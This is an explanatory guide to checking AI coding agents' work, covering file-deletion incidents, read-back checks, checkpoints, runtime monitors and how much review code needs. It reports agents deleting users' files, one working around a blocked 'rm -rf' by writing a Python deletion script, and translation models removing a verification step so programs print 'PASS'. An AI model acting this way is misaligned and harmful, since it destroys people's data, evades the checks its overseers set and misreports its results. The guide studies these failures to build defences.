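In July 2025, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI lost a user's files after a similar mistake. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the agent failed to create a folder, continued as if it existed, and overwrote all but one of the files it tried to move there. That explanation is in doubt, because commenters in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage point out that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name, and that the user had written his analysis with AI's help. If the folder was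 missing, listing it before moving anything would have shown this. Moving one file and then looking for it would also have revealed some other causes, while putting only that file at risk.

A year later, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), said this happened most often when Codex was running with full access and no sandbox, and the model tried to point the variable `HOME` at a temporary folder but then deleted the user's real home folder. Sottiaux doesn't say why this went wrong. The agent may have run each command in a new shell, which would have reset `HOME` to its original value. Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, according to a Renascence news briefing that relays a report by The Decoder.

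### Reading the state back

An agent can treat each step as a component with a contract, so that the postcondition of one step has to imply the precondition of the next. Suppose the task is to move 40 files into a new folder called `project`. For the move, the procedure is:

1. **State the precondition.** `project` exists and is empty, and the old folder contains the 40 files.
2. **Check it and run the command.** The check should come immediately before the command, because another program or person may change something in between, as Grigorev did.
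3. **Read the resulting state.** List both folders again. The command's own message is not enough.
4. **Compare it with the postcondition.** All 40 names should be in `project`, and none in the old folder.
5. **Continue, repair or stop.** If all 40 files are in `project`, the agent can continue. If three are still in the old folder because another program had them open, it can try those again. If a file is in neither folder, the agent should stop, because further commands could overwrite data that somebody might still recover.

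Reading the state back is necessary because many commands report success in situations that the next step can't handle:

| Command | What can happen despite a success code | What to read back |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir -p project` | The folder already existed and contains old files | The folder's contents |
| `rm -f report.txt` | There was no such file, perhaps because the agent was in the wrong folder | The current folder, before deleting |
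| `curl -o data.csv` with a web address | The server sent an error page, which is now in `data.csv` | The first lines of the file |
| `server &` | The server started in the background and crashed a second later | The server's answer to a test request |

It's best to write the comparison as code where possible. A model that has just tried to move 40 files may read a list of 39 names and still report that the move worked, but a program that compares the two counts will detect the difference.

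If a repair fails, the agent should return to a known state before trying something else. Gyawali and colleagues warn that partial results otherwise accumulate and leave the system inconsistent. Limiting the number of attempts also helps, since each one can cause more damage.

### Checkpoints, repeatable steps and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a workflow can continue, together with a record of the steps completed. Checkpoints are useful just before a risky step and just after a slow one. If step 40 of 50 fails and there is a checkpoint after step 35, the agent only has to repeat five steps.

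If the agent sends an email in step 37 and is then restored to a checkpoint from step 35, it may send the email again. The record of emails, payments and other outside actions has to be stored separately from the checkpoint, because restoring the checkpoint would otherwise erase it.

A step is safe to repeat if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Programmers call such a step idempotent. Setting a price to 50 euros is idempotent, but raising it by 5 euros isn't. Idempotence matters most when it's unclear whether a step worked, for example when a connection breaks after the agent has requested a payment. Many payment services let the sender attach a unique number to each request and ignore a second request with the same number, so the agent can safely resend the original request.

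Some steps can't be rolled back, but a later action, called a compensating action, can make up for them. For example, suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds that the conference is sold out. It can cancel the hotel and then the flight. Each cancellation can also fail, so it needs a read-back check and should be safe to repeat. Cancelling may not fully undo the booking, because the airline might keep a fee.

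The order of the steps should depend partly on which ones can be compensated for. In this example, the agent should have bought the conference ticket first if it was the hardest to get, or at least checked that tickets were available. A step that nothing can compensate for, such as publishing a customer's private data, should come last and only after somebody has approved it.

### The log-archiving script with checks

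The log-archiving script can follow the same procedure. This version is for Linux with the GNU tools, and it assumes that `/backup` exists, preferably on another disk:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
set -euo pipefail
stop() { echo "Stopped: $1" >&2; exit 1; }

cd /logs
run="/backup/logs-$(date +%F-%H%M%S)"
mkdir "$run"

# 1. Record the list once
find . -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -print0 > "$run/list"
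wanted=$(tr -cd '\0' < "$run/list" | wc -c)
[ "$wanted" -gt 0 ] || stop "no old log files"

# 2. Archive the files on the list
tar -czf "$run/old.tgz" --null -T "$run/list"

# 3. Read the archive back
saved=$(tar -tzf "$run/old.tgz" | wc -l)
[ "$saved" -eq "$wanted" ] || stop "$saved of $wanted files archived"
tar -dzf "$run/old.tgz" || stop "archive and log files differ"

# 4. Delete the files on the same list
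xargs -0 rm -- < "$run/list"
```

The script creates a new folder for each run, and `mkdir` fails if that folder already exists, so last month's archive is safe. It also runs `find` only once to fix the original script's timing problem, separates the names with null characters to handle spaces, and has `tar` read the list itself so that the files aren't split into batches.

The third part counts the files in the archive to test whether it is complete. If somebody changed the script back to `xargs tar`, the archive would again contain only about 700 of the 5,000 files, and the script would stop before deleting anything. The count doesn't show whether the copies are good, so `tar -d` compares each file in the archive with the original. The script needs both checks because `tar -d` can't detect a file missing from the archive. Both would still pass if the archive contained one file twice and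 lacked another. Comparing the sorted file names would detect this.

`xargs` still splits the deletion into batches, which is harmless. If `rm` fails halfway, the remaining files stay in `/logs`, and the next run archives and deletes them, so the whole script is safe to repeat. Rerunning only the last line with an old list could delete logs that were never archived, because many programs start a new `app.log` after somebody removes the old one.

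A program could still write to an old log file between the comparison and the deletion, and the new lines would be lost. This is unlikely, because the interval is short and the files haven't changed for a month. Anyone who can't accept the risk has to stop the programs that write the logs before the comparison.

### Enforcing rules on an agent's actions

Grigorev had told Claude not to touch the live platform, but an instruction in a conversation works only if the model follows it and correctly predicts what its command will do. A runtime monitor is a separate program that intercepts each action and applies fixed rules to it before it takes effect.

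*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a financial transaction, the condition is that the amount exceeds a limit, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also make the agent re-examine what it has done. For the log files, a rule could be triggered whenever an agent is about to delete a file in `/logs`, and block the deletion if no verified archive contains that file. The agent could still choose its own commands, as long as it archived each log file before deleting it.

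A rule like this reacts only when the dangerous action is next. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor designed to intervene earlier. It groups an agent's possible situations into a small number of abstract states, then estimates how likely each state is to lead to a violation later. In tests without monitoring, an agent that carries out physical tasks broke a safety rule in 40.63% of cases. Early intervention leaves more room for repair, but it can also interrupt runs that would have ended safely. If the monitor stops the agent whenever the risk is 30%, and its estimates are accurate, this happens in seven out of ten interventions.

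Checking a workflow while it runs need not slow it down much, because a model usually takes seconds to choose its next command. ProbGuard needs 5 to 8 milliseconds per decision with the smallest sets of states, 28 milliseconds with 16 states, and under 50 with 32.

*ProbGuard* criticises AgentSpec because people have to write its rules by hand for each kind of task, and rules written by a model may be wrong or incomplete. A rule that checks only the command also can't distinguish a harmless `make clean` from a destructive one.

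An agent can still fail its task when a monitor blocks most of its unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that even when monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Part of the reason may be that the chance of missing at least one unsafe action grows with each attempt. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions and the monitor independently stops each with a probability of 94%, the chance that it stops all ten is only 54%. The agent also has to find another way to do the task after each block. According to the survey, runtime monitors are the most practical of the methods it compares, but their guarantees cover only the next step or the next few.

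*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking actions can also make agents more successful. It used a benchmark that judges only the final state and whose tools carry out actions even if they violate the stated policy. Suppose an airline's policy forbids cancelling a certain kind of ticket, but the booking system allows it. An agent that cancels one receives a success message, so it has no reason to look for a mistake, and the ticket may be impossible to restore. A fixed check before the cancellation prevents this and lets the agent offer the customer something else. Whether a rule helps therefore depends partly on whether the agent has a permitted way to finish the task.

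A rule that blocks a particular command is easy to get around, even by accident, because there are many ways to do something like delete a file. Grigorev recalls a post, so the account is second-hand, by someone who had blocked `rm -rf`. Codex reported that it couldn't run the command and wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead. A rule that covers deletion itself is stronger than one that looks for `rm`. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it with any command. Grigorev decided full separation was too much work for a project he runs alone. Instead, he moved the new website into its own Terraform project, switched on deletion protection and set up a nightly backup that doesn't depend on Terraform or the database.

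## Deciding when the evidence is enough

Every check takes time and misses some faults, so someone eventually has to decide whether to use the code or keep checking it. That decision depends on how likely the code is to still be wrong after passing those checks, and on how much damage a remaining fault could do.

### What a passed test suite is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 70% of them are correct. A test suite accepts 98% of the correct programs and 20% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 686 of the 700 correct programs and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. Of the 746 programs that pass, 686, or 92%, are correct.

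Odds make it easier to see which error rate matters more. Before the tests, the odds that a program is correct are 7 to 3. Passing multiplies them by 0.98/0.20 = 4.9, giving about 11.4 to 1, or 92% again. This factor depends mostly on how many wrong programs pass. Halving that rate to 10% would double the factor to 9.8, while passing every correct program would only raise it to 5.

The share of the model's programs that are correct before testing also matters. On hard tasks, where that share is perhaps 10%, a program that passes the same tests is correct only 35% of the time. An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass will eventually return a program for these tasks too, and the user will see the same passing result as on an easier task.

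### When a second check helps

Suppose a second check has the same acceptance rates as the first. If its misses are independent of the first check's, it accepts 12 of the remaining 60 wrong programs and about 672 of the 686 correct ones, so 98% of the programs that pass both checks are correct. If the second check accepts exactly the same programs as the first, that share stays at 92%. If it accepts half of the 60 wrong programs, the share is 96%.

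A second check is most useful when it looks for a different kind of fault from the first. Kadam cites a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the web programs that worked correctly. More tests of ordinary use would not reveal those weaknesses, but a security analysis might.

Human and model reviewers suggest different improvements. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the quality improvements that people had suggested for the same changes. It also made many other suggestions, about 40% of which were meaningful.

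In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much a model adds as a second check on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, all of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. They used stricter tests and a further review of the labels to classify 55 of the patches as wrong and 35 as correct. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the wrong patches and 33 of the correct ones.

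When Opus accepts a patch, the odds that the patch is correct are multiplied by about 2.1. If 83% of passing patches are correct, as the researchers estimate for Django, 91% of those that Opus accepts will be correct. When the researchers repeated 20 reviews, no verdict changed, so asking the same model again would probably add little. At low effort, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches.

These figures may make the reviewer look worse than it is. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require what the failing test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes during training, and reviews that relied on this memory accepted wrong patches more often.

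*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of known defects, found that the best AI review systems catch about a third of them. It recommends using these systems to assist human reviewers, not to decide what to merge. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. A team should therefore test an AI reviewer on known defects before relying on it.

### What a simple check let through

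Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, show what can get past a weak check. They had three models translate 30 small scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing code that runs many calculations at once. They used two translation systems and obtained 999 translations they could examine. About 700 passed a simple check, which accepted a translation if it compiled, finished without an error code and printed no failure message.

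A stricter check, in which a model examined the programs and their output, rejected 117 of those 700. That is 11.7% of all 999 translations, but 16.7% of those that had passed, which is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to trust a passing program. The 117 failures were:

| How the translation escaped the simple check | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder code | 31 | The program only filled its output with zeros |
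| Numerical error | 28 | Values in an image were wrong by up to 255 |
| Skipped verification | 25 | The program printed "PASS" after the model had removed the comparison with the right answer |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code always used 0.3, although the test asked for 0.001 |
| Indexing or memory error | 9 | The program ignored one dimension of the data |
| Random-number error | 4 | Several elements shared a starting value that each should have had to itself |
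| Main calculation not run | 2 | The reported running time was not a number |
| Other | 6 | – |

In the cases where verification was skipped, the oracle was part of the program the model was rewriting, so the model could remove it. Comparing each translation's output with the original program's would probably have caught many of the 117 failures without a second model.

The stricter check can also be wrong. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three models that wrote the translations, and the researchers don't report checking its verdicts by hand. It rejected 61 of DeepSeek's own translations, but it may still have missed the kinds of mistakes that DeepSeek makes.

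### Matching the checks to the risk

Another check is worth running if it prevents more damage on average than it costs. In the first example, 8% of the programs that pass are wrong, and an independent second check would catch 80% of these, or about 6.4% of all passing programs. If the check takes 10 euros of somebody's time, it is worth running if a fault would cost more than about 156 euros, ignoring the cost of false alarms.

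People rarely know these numbers precisely, but they can still judge what the code needs:

1. Find out whether its effects can be undone, and for how long. If they can't, the evidence has to come before the code touches anything real.
2. Work out how many files, people or other systems a fault could reach.
3. Estimate how long the code will stay in use. Over several years it will meet inputs that nobody tried, and somebody will have to change it.
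4. Ask what the oracle is based on. A written rule or an older program that works is stronger than a model's guess at the right answer.

How much evidence the code needs depends on whether its effects can be undone, how far they reach and how long the code will be in use. The strength of the oracle limits how much evidence automatic checks can provide. If they can't provide enough, it's better to find a stronger oracle or limit the possible damage, for example with a backup or narrower permissions. Running more tests with the same weak oracle won't help much.

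| | Throwaway query | Deletion script | Payment function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo, if access to the database is read-only | Only with a backup | Partly, through refunds |
| Reach | One person's question | Every file the script is allowed to delete | Every customer |
| Lifetime | Minutes | One run, or years if it runs on a schedule | Years |
| Oracle | A figure the user already knows | Every deleted file must be in the archive | Written price rules and the payment provider's records |
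| Suitable checks | Compare one result with the known figure | Trial run on an overlay, list of deletions, comparison with the archive, approval | Boundary and property-based tests, security analysis, trial payments, human review, release to a few customers first |

If somebody will use the query's answer to decide whether to close a product, the query needs more checking, and a second query, written independently, is worth the effort. For the deletion script, the trial run needs a realistic number of files, because the log-archiving script worked with 20 files and failed with 5,000. For the payment function, at least one test should send the same request twice and confirm that the customer pays only once.

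### What human reviewers catch

Reviewers can object to things that no test measures. The maintainers in METR's study did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed their tests.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so current models may do better.

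The maintainers also rejected some human patches that the projects had merged, although on average they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to an acceptable change. So some of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about.

Projects also turn down changes for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among the unmerged ones, but so were problems with workflow and timing.

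Reviewers also let wrong code through. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, but labelling the change as written by AI made no clear difference.

### When there is more code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company took until the tenth month to reach this target. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

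| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without a comment. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern suggests that reviewers had little more attention to give.

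The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and it doesn't rule out security faults, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

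In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written code than for human-written code. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

Practice in open-source projects is less clear. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents received no review. This may not mean that people neglect agents' work in particular, because in projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human ones. Their comments differed more. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human ones.

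### What to show a reviewer

Someone with ten minutes can't read everything, so they should see the specification first, because only a person can confirm that it matches the request. For the shipping function, they would start with the shop's rule and the resulting shipping costs for a few orders around 50 euros.

For a command, the list of effects comes next, starting with deletions and anything sent over the network. Failing cases are also useful, including inputs on which two candidate programs disagreed, because each gives the reviewer a specific question to answer. A list of 200 passing tests is less useful unless it shows where the expected results came from. Rahman and colleagues recommend separating model-generated claims from evidence a person has confirmed, and showing what remains uncertain.

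A summary can hide faults. The shipping function that stored three expected answers would look perfect in a report that listed only those three orders, but a reviewer who opened the code would notice the problem immediately. Changes to tests, permissions and code that handles money or passwords are therefore worth reading in full, even when a summary is enough for the rest.

### Whether people still have to read the code

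Some people argue that somebody has to read and understand all code before it is used. A specification never covers everything, and a reader may notice what it leaves out. Somebody also has to repair the code when it fails. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, about twice as many as gave that reason for a human-written change.

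Others propose that people read only the specification and the evidence, and leave the code to automatic checks. Nobody could carefully read the million lines in the Bun port, and reviewers at He and colleagues' company were already approving many changes without comment. A person may find more mistakes in a one-page specification than in 2,000 lines of code. But this argument works best when the specification is short, and specifications in the Verus tasks typically ran to hundreds of lines.

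The swapped values in Philipp's SSH code give some support to both views. Reading the specifications would not have revealed them, but Philipp found them by testing the code rather than reading it. An independent oracle, if one exists, can therefore catch something that the specification leaves out.

It is also unclear what happens to software when people stop reading its code. He and his colleagues cite one experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than code written without it, but they also cite research that found weaker understanding and ownership. They consider it an open question how much a person must understand before code ships.

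For code that can affect little and whose results can be checked reliably, the specification and evidence are probably enough. A payment function is worth reading carefully, because the effort is small compared with the damage a fault could do. A team that stops reading most changes can still have somebody read a random sample in full. If 60 randomly chosen changes contain no serious fault, the rate among all changes is probably below 5%, because a higher rate would produce a sample with none less than one time in 20. This assumes that the reader would recognise a serious fault, which the team can test by planting a few.
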